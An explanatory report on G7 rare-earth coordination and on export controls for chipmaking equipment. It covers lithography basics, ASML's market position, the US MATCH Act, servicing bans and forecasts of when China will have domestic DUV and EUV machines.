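The G7 countries agreed in June 2026 to coordinate their stockpiles. They also set a target of getting no more than 60 percent of their rare-earth imports from any single country by 2030, according to FEE's *Undermining the Market* (2026), a commentary from a free-market group. They had not settled who would pay. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, told the Financial Times that "we will all pay a national security premium". Before the summit, Payne and Scheyder reported that European officials questioned who would pay and how far along the supply chain support should go. The officials also resisted a plan to set prices with an AI model developed by the Pentagon because they feared it would give Washington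 too much influence.

Each government gains if another pays first, and American and European manufacturers already benefit from Japan's long support for Lynas.

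## Chipmaking machines: who controls them and how access is cut off

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan, whose governments are now paying for a second source of rare earths, together dominate the supply of another critical input. Their companies make nearly all the machines that China needs for advanced chips. The three governments restrict sales mainly to keep China from making such chips. The weak point of this policy is that the most important machines come from a single company, ASML, in the Netherlands, which Washington doesn't govern.

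### How lithography prints a chip

A factory builds a chip layer by layer on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, it coats the wafer with photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical that South Korea still buys mostly from Japan. A lithography machine then shines light onto a mask, a plate that carries the layer's pattern, and projects a shrunken image of the pattern onto the wafer. The light changes the photoresist so that a chemical can wash part of it away. Other machines then etch the uncovered material or deposit something new on it. An advanced chip has dozens of layers, and each must line up with the one below to within a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre).

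A standard formula gives the finest repeated lines that a machine can print in one exposure:

line width = k × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the machine can focus. The factor k depends on the photoresist, the mask and the factory's skill, and for dense lines it can't fall below 0.25. The widths in this table assume a k of 0.3.

| Type of machine | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Finest lines in one exposure |
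|---|---|---|---|
| DUV without water | 193 nm | 0.93 | 62 nm |
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 43 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 12 nm |

Immersion DUV machines hold a layer of very pure water between the last lens and the wafer. Water bends light more than air does, so the lens can focus a wider cone of light and print lines about a third finer at the same wavelength.

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength about 14 times shorter than that of deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Air and glass both absorb this light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. To produce the light, a laser hits tiny droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. Each machine has more than 100,000 components, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. ASML had early versions in 2006, but chipmakers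 didn't use EUV in commercial production until 2019.

### Reaching 7 nm with older machines

Names such as "7 nm" refer to generations of chips, not to the size of anything on them. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, spaced the closest wires on its first 7 nm chips about 40 nm apart from centre to centre, so each was roughly 20 nm wide. An immersion machine can't print lines that fine in one exposure, so when TSMC began making 7 nm chips on immersion machines in 2018, it printed the same layer several times.

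A factory without EUV can make lines closer together than its machines can print in one pass. One way is to split the pattern between two masks, printing and etching every second line, then the lines in between. Another is to print widely spaced lines, coat their sides with a thin film and remove the original lines. The remaining film forms two fine lines for every one printed, and repeating the process gives four. Both methods need many more etching and deposition steps, so the factory relies more heavily on other restricted machines.

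Every extra pass can also ruin some chips. Suppose ten layers need four exposures each instead of one, which adds 30 passes. If 99 percent of the chips survive each extra pass, only 74 percent survive all 30. The extra exposures also take up machine time. A chip with 50 layers would need 80 exposures instead of 50, so the factory would need 60 percent more lithography capacity to make the same number of wafers.

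Chinese engineers have used repeated printing to make Huawei's Ascend AI chips, according to *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), an article on the Dutch technology news site IO+. The restrictions on EUV thus increased Chinese factories' demand for immersion machines.

### Who makes the machines

ASML makes all the world's commercial EUV machines and has 98.7 percent of the market for immersion DUV machines. It relies on about 5,100 suppliers, a few of which would be extremely hard to replace. A subsidiary of the German company Zeiss, partly owned by ASML, makes the optics and supplies EUV parts only to ASML. Trumpf, also German, makes the lasers that hit tin to produce EUV light. In 2013, ASML bought Cymer, the San Diego company that developed the EUV light source. ASML's contracts bar its core suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else.

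Two Japanese companies, Nikon and Canon, also make lithography machines. Nikon still sells a few immersion machines, and Canon sells older types. Neither turned EUV into a commercial product. ASML succeeded after more than a decade of costly development, and three of its customers, TSMC, Intel and Samsung, invested in the company to keep the work going.

The United States has no large lithography company of its own, but American companies lead in several other kinds of chipmaking machine. The market shares given here for those other machines are rough.

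| Machines | Main suppliers | Share of the market |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | 100 percent |
| Immersion DUV lithography | ASML, Nikon | ASML 98.7 percent |
| Coating wafers with photoresist and developing it | Tokyo Electron (Japan) | About 90 percent |
| Etching | Lam Research and Applied Materials (US), Tokyo Electron | Most of the market between them |
| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | American companies about 90 percent for several types |
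| Inspection and measurement | KLA (US) | More than half |

The allies' combined share of the most advanced lithography is therefore close to 100 percent, but America's own share is zero. If the Dutch government dropped out, export controls on that market would cover only Nikon's small output. In etching, an American ban that Japan didn't join would mostly move orders from Lam Research to Tokyo Electron.

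### How Washington reaches a Dutch machine

American export rules apply most simply to goods that leave the United States. Lam Research needs a licence to ship an etching machine from America to an advanced Chinese chip factory. ASML ships its machines from the Netherlands, so Washington bases its claim of authority over them on what they contain and how ASML made them.

The first basis for that claim is American parts. A foreign product usually falls under American rules if controlled American parts make up more than 25 percent of its value. A €60 million machine with €12 million of such parts would be at 20 percent, so the rules wouldn't cover it. In October 2023 the US government lowered the threshold to zero for some immersion machines going to advanced Chinese factories, so a single controlled American part was enough to bring one of those machines under the rules.

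The foreign direct product rule goes further, because it can cover a product that contains no American parts. It applies to a machine made directly from certain American technology or software, or in a plant whose major equipment came from such technology. Washington used the rule against Huawei in 2020 and has since extended it to chipmaking machines that contain chips made with American technology. Most of the world's chip factories use American machines, so the extended rule reaches almost any chipmaking machine with modern electronics.

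Since October 2022, American law has also required American citizens and residents, including those who work for foreign companies, to have a licence to help advanced Chinese chip factories.

A company that ignored these rules could face fines, seizure of its assets and the loss of American technology, according to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. Losing American technology would devastate ASML, which can't build an EUV machine without Cymer's light source. But it would also stop ASML's deliveries to Intel and to TSMC, which makes Nvidia's AI chips. Washington would find this heaviest penalty hard to use because it would badly hurt American companies.

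Washington has mostly used these powers to bargain with its allies. It asks the Dutch and Japanese governments to require export licences, and exempts their companies from some American rules if they do. When ASML wants to sell a restricted machine to China, it applies to the Dutch government, which can refuse. Dutch officials have the company's records and control the border, so a Dutch refusal is much easier to enforce than an American claim over a machine that never enters the United States.

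### From one blocked sale to a wide set of controls

The controls began with a single machine and gradually spread to older models.

| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The Netherlands, under American pressure, blocks ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China |
| October 2022 | The United States restricts machines and American staff going to advanced Chinese chip factories |
| July 2023 | Japan starts requiring licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment |
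| September 2023 | The Netherlands starts requiring licences for ASML's NXT:2000i and newer immersion machines |
| October 2023 | The United States extends its own rules to the older NXT:1970i and 1980i when they are going to advanced factories |
| By January 2024 | The Netherlands has revoked some licences it had granted for the NXT:2050i and 2100i |
| September 2024 | The Netherlands takes over the licensing of the NXT:1970i and 1980i |
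| December 2024 | The United States blacklists about 140 more organisations and widens its foreign direct product rule, but exempts Dutch and Japanese exports |

Almost a year passed between the American rules of October 2022 and the first Dutch ones, and ASML could still ship some newly restricted machines under licence until the end of 2023. Chinese chipmakers used this time to buy machines. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14 percent (about €2.9 billion) in 2022 to 26 percent in 2023 and 36 percent (about €10.2 billion) in 2024, according to ASML's annual reports. Part of the increase came from older orders that ASML could finally fill while customers elsewhere were delaying theirs. The share was still nearly a third in 2025 (Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*) and will probably be about 20 percent in 2026 (Faisal (2026), in *Dutch PM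 to Press Trump on MATCH Act*).

The current rules also depend heavily on who the buyer is. Chinese factories that make older kinds of chips can still get the NXT:1980Di, even though it can produce 7 to 10 nm chips with repeated printing, according to Asia Times. A licensing officer has to judge what a factory will do with such a machine over the decades it will run. Senator Pete Ricketts calls these rules "a patchwork of entity-based restrictions that Beijing easily bypasses using front companies" (Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*).

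### The MATCH Act

By mid-2026 the Trump administration had not substantially changed the machine controls it inherited, and members of Congress from both parties were trying to write stricter ones into law. They introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, on 2 April 2026. It would give allied countries 150 days to match American controls on selling and servicing chipmaking machines. If they didn't, the US government would have to apply its own controls to their companies.

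The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) would ban sales of all immersion DUV machines, however precise, anywhere in China except to existing factories that foreign companies own and run. This would close the gap that allows sales of the NXT:1980Di, because officials would no longer have to guess what a Chinese buyer wanted it for. For other equipment, officials would ask whether China already makes a comparable machine in high volume. If it does, they could leave that machine off the list, since a ban would achieve little.

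The bill would also stop companies from servicing machines at advanced Chinese factories and at any site linked to firms such as Huawei and SMIC. It defines servicing to include installation, repairs, software updates, training and remote advice. The controls would expire after five years.

Officials could extend the 150-day deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was already taking firm steps to comply. Chinese buyers might then have eight months to stock up, a risk the bill mentions.

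Lawmakers have weakened the bill since April. A House committee removed a blanket ban on cryogenic etching machines, which cut deep, narrow holes in very cold wafers (Tom's Hardware, *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*). On 8 December House Republicans included a softer version of the bill in the annual defence bill. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said this version would still ban the use of American technology in several advanced machines that companies may now export to China (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

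The MATCH Act was not yet law on 9 December 2026. Congress was on track to pass it within days, according to The Business Times (*New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). But the Senate had introduced its own defence bill within hours of the House's, and it was unclear how the two chambers would reconcile them (Political Wire, *GOP in Disarray as Defense Bill Deal Unravels*, 2026). Senator Ruben Gallego had already suggested that the MATCH Act was too broad and might slip into 2027 (IO+, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, 2026). ASML publicly opposed the act (Boero, *Le géant européen ASML s'oppose au MATCH Act et s'inquiète des restrictions*, 2026).

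### Machines already in China

A ban on new sales leaves China with the machines it has already bought. Chinese companies spent more than $13 billion on DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and more than 300 may now be running in Chinese factories, according to IO+. The fight over the MATCH Act is therefore largely about servicing the machines China already has.

ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at customers' factories to calibrate machines, replace worn parts and fix faults. ChinaTalk reports that some experts think China's most advanced machines would all stop working within a year without this help, but it doubts that the factories would come to a halt. Most of the engineers who service the machines are local people, and Chinese chipmakers could hire them if the foreign companies left.

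The American companies Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA can't service machines at advanced Chinese factories, but those factories have kept making chips. This makes a general collapse in production within a year look unlikely. It is weaker evidence about lithography, because Chinese companies can supply many etching and deposition machines themselves but have no comparable replacement for ASML's lithography machines.

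Spare parts would probably be harder to replace than engineers. The lasers in DUV machines wear out, and ASML's subsidiary Cymer and the Japanese company Gigaphoton make the replacements. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might be able to supply some. Unauthorised copies of parts are also common in the industry. It isn't clear how strictly governments would apply a servicing ban to a supplier such as Gigaphoton, which could deliver a laser without ASML touching the machine.

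Factories could also strip broken machines for parts to repair others, so the number in use would fall gradually. Nobody outside the factories knows what the real loss rates would be, but suppose China has 300 machines and normally loses 2 percent a year. After five years it would have about 271, or about 177 if a servicing ban raised the annual loss to 10 percent. The ban would have removed about 94 working machines, and the rest would probably break down more often and print less accurately.

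### Resale and second-hand parts

A buyer that can't get a licence can try to buy through someone who can. Whole lithography machines are much harder to smuggle than AI chips, because they are enormous and need specialists to install them. ASML's engineers would notice a machine in the wrong factory, as long as they were still servicing it. A complete servicing ban would therefore also remove some of the people best placed to see where the machines are and what they are making.

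Parts are easier to move than whole machines. The Chinese team behind an experimental EUV machine reportedly took components from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, using chains of intermediary companies to hide the buyer (AI Futures Project). The MATCH Act would restrict the final user as well as the first sale, so a resold machine would still be controlled. It couldn't stop every small diversion, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. lawmakers aim to ban export of DUV chipmaking and etching tools*. A few diverted parts can help a research team but would not supply the hundreds of working machines that a chip industry needs.

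### What the controls cost the suppliers

Economists at the New York Fed and elsewhere studied American companies whose Chinese customers the United States had put under export controls (Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and Silva, *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, 2024). After the announcements, the average supplier's shares fell about 2.5 percent relative to what the market would predict, a loss of about $857 million in market value per company and $130 billion in total. The suppliers' bank borrowing, profits and employment also declined.

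The affected suppliers cut ties with Chinese customers, including some that the controls didn't cover. The economists found no sign that the suppliers made up for this with new customers in the United States or friendly countries. These results cover many industries, and the dollar figures mostly reflect very large companies, since a 2.5 percent fall worth $857 million implies an average value of about $34 billion. Share prices reflect the losses investors expected, which could differ from the companies' actual losses. But employment and profits also fell, which suggests that the harm went beyond a brief drop in share prices.

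ASML's experience has been different so far, because its Chinese sales more than tripled in the two years after October 2022. The MATCH Act could reverse that. The research firm Morningstar put €5 billion to €7 billion of Chinese sales at risk, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). That is 15 to 21 percent of ASML's 2025 sales of €32.7 billion. Morningstar added that demand from other customers is strong enough for ASML to sell most of the machines elsewhere. If so, losing China would cost ASML unusually little during the AI boom. Its income from servicing machines already in China, usually estimated at $1 billion to $1.5 billion, would be harder to replace.

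American toolmakers already can't service advanced Chinese factories, while their allied competitors ASML and Tokyo Electron can. Servicing in China can bring in up to a quarter of a company's income, according to ChinaTalk. The bill's sponsors want to end this difference. To the Dutch, that change looks like the US government making allies share the cost of an American policy.

Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely ill-advised", and his trade minister flew to Washington on 9 December to lobby against it. The foreign ministry told Politico that controls reaching across borders are "unacceptable between partners". China also increased the pressure on foreign suppliers in 2026 by adopting decrees that threaten heavy penalties for companies that break contracts to obey foreign sanctions. ASML could then break Chinese law by following American law, and vice versa.

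### The case for tighter controls

Supporters of export controls think lithography is the best place to slow China's AI industry because there are so few suppliers. FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group, calls DUV lithography "the single most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain". Officials have to watch one main seller and a few hundred large machines, whereas controlling AI chips means following millions of small products through dealers and data centres in many countries.

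Supporters also say ASML will lose the Chinese market whatever it does. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House China committee, argues that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and then push ASML out. In the timing model, this means China is already replacing the machines as fast as it can, so selling more of them wins ASML no lasting goodwill or market share.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says the opposite, that limiting sales would only make Chinese rivals build their own machines faster. ASML has an obvious interest in this argument, but there is some evidence for it. Chinese chipmakers have bought far more domestic etching and deposition machines since the controls made foreign ones harder to get. They were reluctant to use domestic lithography machines while they could buy better ones from ASML, so Chinese toolmakers didn't get the factory experience they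 need. Dassen is probably right that a complete ban would give those toolmakers more customers. But they would still need a working machine to sell, so a ban could cause a long shortage even if it also speeds up the replacement.

Writing the controls into law would make them more effective at denying China the machines but less useful for coercion. A president could no longer bargain the controls away, as Washington did with newer technology restrictions in 2025 to get rare earths, so Chinese negotiators would have less reason to ask for relief. ChinaTalk suggests that China might also retaliate less against a law the president couldn't reverse, but acknowledges that Beijing might not care which branch of government was responsible. Beijing has already condemned the bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*),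 and it could hold back rare earths again.

### The case against weaponizing a shared supply chain

The strongest objections concern the allies more than China. In 1982 President Reagan ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to continue, and Reagan withdrew the order a few months later. ChinaTalk doubts that the MATCH Act would end the same way. European leaders thought the pipeline was vital to their energy security, whereas chip controls mainly threaten the sales of particular companies. The Dutch and Japanese governments have also discussed these controls with the United States for years and already accept American help in stopping banned machines from reaching China through other countries.

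That may be right about the immediate reaction, but the allies could weaken the controls without openly defying Washington, by interpreting their rules narrowly, approving doubtful licences or inspecting less often. CoCom's many exceptions weakened its controls in a similar way. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, has said that allies must agree on export restrictions through consultation.

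Foreign companies may also try to do without American technology. Under the 25 percent threshold, a manufacturer could escape American rules by replacing some of its American parts. Under a zero threshold, it would have to replace all of them, along with any American software and perhaps any chip made on American machines. This is close to impossible for ASML but could be more practical for companies that make simpler equipment. Those companies would have good reason to choose non-American suppliers each time they design a new model.

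## How fast China is replacing foreign chipmaking machines

Chinese chipmakers have good reason to avoid foreign suppliers, and they can now buy most kinds of machine from a Chinese company. Chinese machines made up 35 percent of their purchases in 2025, up from 25 percent in 2024 and above the government's 30 percent target, according to industry association figures in TrendForce's *China's Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026). Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* gives a lower figure of 23.2 percent for 2025, up from 8 percent in 2021, and forecasts 39 percent by 2030. The two figures presumably cover different things. Financial News' *China's Semiconductor Equipment Self-Reliance Exceeds 35%* (2026) puts the market at $55.9 billion a year, so the difference is worth about $6.6 billion. Chinese suppliers have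 made far less progress in lithography than either average suggests.

### Etching, deposition and cleaning

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has estimated Chinese companies' share of world sales for each type of machine. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* gives their share of sales to Chinese factories.

| Machines | Share of world sales, 2019 | Share of world sales, 2024 | Share of Chinese purchases, 2025 |
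|---|---|---|---|
| Etching and cleaning | Under 3 percent | Almost 9 percent | Over 40 percent (etching) |
| Deposition | 2 percent | 7 percent | Over 40 percent |
| Inspection and measurement | – | – | 25 percent |
| Lithography | Very small | At most 4 percent | 18 percent, mostly for older chips and packaging |

Chinese companies' shares of world sales look low partly because China buys only about 40 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment. If these companies sold only at home, 9 percent of world sales would be a little over a fifth of the Chinese market.

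The largest Chinese toolmaker is Naura, a state-backed company that makes etching, deposition and cleaning machines. Its sales grew by about 45 percent a year, from 6.05 billion yuan in 2020 to 39.35 billion yuan (about $5.5 billion) in 2025. The 2025 figure comes from the list of recent results in Quartr's *NAURA Technology Group (002371) Q3 2024 earnings summary*. Naura rose from eighth in the world in 2022 to fifth in 2025, behind ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron (China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026)). ACM Research, which specialises in cleaning machines, sold $901 million worth of equipment in 2025.

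Some of these machines are good enough for foreign customers. The Chinese company AMEC makes etching machines that can work on 5 nm chips, and TSMC and the Korean memory maker SK Hynix use them, according to TrendForce's *ASML EUV Dominance & China's Semiconductor Equipment Push* (2025).

China has made much less progress on the more difficult machines in each category. Chinese companies had less than 1 percent of the 2024 market for atomic layer deposition machines, which build films one layer of atoms at a time and matter most for advanced chips. A few of the gains came from buying a foreign company. China has 35 percent of the world market for machines that strip off used photoresist, level with Japan, but the leading supplier is Mattson, an American firm that a Beijing state investor bought in 2016.

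Lithography machines are harder to replace than most other chipmaking machines. Each brand shifts the printed pattern slightly differently, so layers printed on different brands don't line up well. TrendForce says mixing brands ruins so many chips that factories almost never do it. ASML also collects data from customers that process millions of wafers and uses it to improve its next model. A new company has no such data until a factory takes the risk of using its machines.

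### Two decades of lithography programmes

In 2002 the Chinese government hired a new company, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), to develop a DUV machine under the 863 Program, a state research plan. SMEE fell well short, and the government tried again in 2008 with the 02 Special Project. In the early 2010s SMEE earned about $50 million from machines that used krypton fluoride (KrF) lasers, an older and less precise kind of DUV. It then dropped the machines because few customers were interested.

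SMEE built a prototype lithography machine for making 90 nm chips in 2011 but has hardly sold any since, according to AI Futures Project. A Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine". SMEE found lasting customers for simpler lithography machines used in packaging, the step that connects finished chips to each other and to circuit boards.

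SMEE has also been working on an immersion machine for 28 nm chips. One of its shareholders announced in December 2023 that the machine was ready, then deleted the post. Two years later SMEE won a government contract worth about $16 million for a KrF machine that prints 110 nm lines, which is probably a better guide to what it can reliably make.

A newer company, Yuliangsheng, has moved faster. It started in 2022 and belongs to SiCarrier, a toolmaker with close links to Huawei. By September 2025, SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's 28 nm immersion machine.

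### A forecast based on ASML's history

In June 2026, the forecasting group AI Futures Project estimated when Chinese chipmakers would use Chinese lithography machines in large-scale commercial production. It set separate milestones for immersion DUV machines making 7 nm chips and EUV machines making 5 nm chips. Both milestones come well after first commercial use, the second stage of catching up, but China could reach them before it has enough machines for all its factories.

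The forecast uses two methods. The industry-level method measures how long the world's chip industry took to go from early development to commercial production, then adds that time to the year China started. The product-level method finds the old ASML machine that most resembles China's best current one, then adds the time ASML and its customers took to get from that machine to commercial production. For each method, the first row gives the earliest date and the second row gives the latest.

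| Machine and method | Time the leaders took | Chinese starting point | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV, industry | 30 years, from the first research machine (1988) to TSMC's 7 nm chips (2018) | Founding of SMEE, 2002 | 2032 |
| | 27 years, from ASML's first KrF machine (1991) to TSMC's 7 nm chips (2018) | SMEE's first KrF machine, 2011 | 2038 |
| DUV, product | 8 years, from ASML's machines of 2007 to the NXT:1980Di (2015) | Yuliangsheng prototype, 2025 | 2033 |
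| | 11 years, from ASML's machines of 2007 to TSMC's 7 nm chips (2018) | Yuliangsheng prototype, 2025 | 2036 |
| EUV, industry | 23 years, from an American research consortium (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm chips (2020) | "Made in China 2025" plan, 2015 | 2038 |
| | The same 23 years | Huawei's push into chipmaking machines, 2021 | 2044 |
| EUV, product | 12 years, from ASML's demonstration machines of 2008 to TSMC's 5 nm chips (2020) | EUV prototype, 2025 | 2037 |
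| | 14 years, from the demonstration machines of 2006 to TSMC's 5 nm chips (2020) | EUV prototype, 2025 | 2039 |

Both methods put DUV at about 2035. For EUV the midpoints are 2041 and 2038.

The forecast's biggest weakness is that it relies on ASML alone. Using ASML's schedule assumes China will succeed where Nikon and Canon failed. But that schedule may be slower than necessary. Chipmakers had no use for a 7 nm machine until they had worked through earlier generations, and TSMC started making 7 nm chips three years after the NXT:1980Di came out. China already knows which machine it needs and has customers waiting.

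The industry-level dates also depend on which events AI Futures Project paired. It matched SMEE's founding in 2002 with the first research machine, and SMEE's first KrF machine with ASML's. These pairings are reasonable, but SMEE achieved little in its first decade, so 2002 may be the wrong year to start counting. Adding the 30 years to 2011 would give 2041, and adding the 27 years to 2002 would give 2029. The agreement between the two DUV methods isn't much reassurance either, because both rely on the date of TSMC's 7 nm chips.

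Other forecasts are harder to compare because they use vaguer milestones. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. AI Futures Project points out that ASML's EUV machines stayed pre-commercial for 13 years, so China could have pre-commercial EUV machines in 2030 and might still be more than a decade from commercial production.

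A group of Chinese academics and industry executives suggested that the five-year plan running to 2030 aim for a secure 28 nm production chain, stable 14 nm production and a trial 7 nm line with only domestic equipment. If China met those targets, large-scale 7 nm production would probably follow in the early 2030s, at the early end of the forecast.

### The first Chinese immersion machines

The most important news since the forecast is that a state-backed company in Shanghai has started making immersion DUV machines, as The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported on 27 July 2026. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) identified the company as Aishengna, which two state-owned investors set up in August 2023 and which has taken in engineers from Yuliangsheng and SMEE.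 Aishengna planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML shipped 131 in 2025, according to Sterling's article *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*.

The term "mass production" overstates an output of five machines. Aishengna had delivered all five by 30 July, and chipmakers had begun testing them on their production lines (DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026)). TrendForce reported when SMIC began its tests that a new DUV machine usually needs at least a year of adjustment before it is stable enough for production. Commercial chips from the Aishengna machines are therefore unlikely before the second half of 2027. For now, the machines are working prototypes or close to it. Nobody has published how many wafers they process an hour or how accurately they line up layers.

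AI Futures Project already expected Yuliangsheng to have a machine in 2027 that resembled ASML's NXT:1950i of 2009, so the news hardly contradicts its forecast. If Aishengna's machine is that good and arrived a year early, the product-level method gives 2032 to 2035 instead of 2033 to 2036. A Chinese factory making 7 nm chips with these machines before 2030 would be a larger surprise. Aishengna's machine could in principle do this with repeated printing, but only if it aligns layers very accurately.

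If Aishengna meets its plan, China will have 25 of these machines by the end of 2027, compared with perhaps 300 foreign DUV machines already in its factories. At the loss rates in the earlier example, 20 new machines a year would easily replace the six that a fleet of 300 loses to normal wear, but not the 30 it might lose in the first year of a servicing ban, even if the new machines worked as well as ASML's.

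The new machines also depend on foreign parts. Tom's Hardware reports that many critical components come from Japan and that late deliveries limited 2026 output to about five machines. If so, to make 20 machines in 2027, Aishengna would need either more Japanese parts or Chinese ones that don't yet exist in quantity. Japan could also stop selling its parts to China.

UBS, the Swiss bank, is more optimistic about China than AI Futures Project. Its analysts expect high-volume manufacturing of Chinese immersion DUV machines in two to five years, or roughly 2028 to 2031, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. Both estimates may be right if UBS means machines for 28 nm chips, because ASML was selling immersion machines about a decade before anyone used them for commercial 7 nm production. But if the Chinese machines can also make 7 nm chips in volume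 by 2031, China will be ahead of AI Futures Project's forecast.

### EUV light but no chips

A team that includes former ASML engineers finished China's best-known EUV machine in Shenzhen in early 2025, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). The machine produces EUV light but had not made a working chip by December 2025. The government wants it to make chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

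The machine can't yet do the job, so it has not reached the first stage of catching up. AI Futures Project had already taken it into account, treating it as the equivalent of ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008. Producing working chips in 2028 or 2030 would be an achievement, but it would still fit a forecast of commercial production in the late 2030s. ASML needed more than ten years to turn its demonstration machines into ones that chipmakers could rely on.

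In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a separate 15-watt EUV light source. The company says that 90 percent of its parts are domestic and that mass production is three to five years away (Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). ASML's strongest industrial source produces 600 watts, and it has tested a 1,000-watt one (van Gerven (2026), in *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept*).

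A more powerful light source shortens each exposure, so a machine that processes 220 wafers an hour at 600 watts might manage only five to ten at 15 watts. According to IEEE Spectrum's *EUV lithography is brightening up*, ASML long considered 250 watts the minimum for high-volume production. Langdao Silex would need about 17 times its current power to reach that. ASML's source started at less than 10 watts, so a weak start doesn't rule out success. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has already reached about 100 watts with a different design.

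A light source is also only one component of a lithography machine. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Korean specialists doubted that China could build a viable EUV machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University suspects that some of these announcements are meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University adds that state-backed researchers are under pressure to show results and want more funding. These motives are good reasons to wait until Chinese EUV machines produce chips before accepting the announcements.

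UBS also doubts that China will have a viable alternative to ASML's EUV machines within a decade. Its analysts studied patents on lasers and light sources and concluded that China is about where ASML was in 2004. ASML's customers started making 5 nm chips 16 years later, so the product-level method would give 2042, a few years later than the forecast's 2037 to 2039. Patents are an imperfect guide because a secret project may not file any, and a company can patent a design it never gets to work.

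### What could bring the dates forward

China can copy a design that already works, so its engineers can skip many of ASML's experiments, such as trying xenon as the fuel for EUV light before settling on tin droplets. China can also hire people who know why ASML made its choices. People involved in the Shenzhen project told Reuters that copying the machines would have been nearly impossible without former ASML staff. China began a recruitment drive in 2019, offering signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), and gave some recruits identity cards with false names.

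Foreign parts let the researchers test a whole machine before Chinese suppliers can make every part. The Shenzhen prototype contains salvaged ASML parts and restricted components from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble EUV and DUV components while cameras record their work. Second-hand parts can be enough to build a prototype, but not to produce 100 machines a year.

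Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The third phase of the Big Fund, China's state chip investment fund, has 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion), more than the first two phases combined, and lithography is one of its targets. ASML's suppliers had to judge whether EUV would ever make a profit, whereas Chinese suppliers know that the state wants an EUV machine and that Chinese chipmakers may want more than 100 a year.

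AI could also help China, and the forecast's base rates don't reflect this because they come from a period that ended in 2020. EUV machines run on millions of lines of code, which AI coding agents can help write. Better simulations might replace some experiments, and automated laboratories could run others faster. If AI and China's other advantages halved the 12 to 14 years ASML needed after its demonstration machines, China would be making 5 nm chips with its own EUV machines in 2031 or 2032. But some of the work can't go much faster, since Zeiss takes months to produce the mirrors for an EUV machine, and engineers still have to run wafers through a machine to find its faults.

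### What could hold them back

Optics are the hardest part of the EUV machine to copy. The Shenzhen prototype lags ASML's machines largely because its team has struggled to obtain optics like those Zeiss makes. Zeiss and the laser maker Trumpf led the world in their fields before they worked on EUV. Many of China's suppliers came out of universities and state laboratories and have never made such parts in quantity.

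A lithography machine also can't print anything without other products that China mostly imports. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (2026) describes this reliance on imports for immersion DUV.

| What the machine needs | Main foreign suppliers | State of Chinese alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | Four Japanese companies, including JSR | Under 1 percent of the market for immersion photoresist |
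| Coating and developing machines | Tokyo Electron | Kingsemi makes machines for 28 nm chips and is working on 14 nm |
| Lasers | Cymer, Gigaphoton, Coherent | RSLaser has a prototype for machines that make 65 and 90 nm chips |

The Chinese company Nata built a photoresist production line and passed a customer's tests in December 2020, but it has sold little since. The chairman of another Chinese producer, Xuzhou B&C, expects mass production of the most important types to take five more years. Chinese chipmakers are more hopeful and speak of "significant progress" (Ma (2026), in *External challenges catalyzing semiconductor supply chain self-sufficiency*). South Korea's slow progress with photoresist is a reason to be cautious about their optimism.

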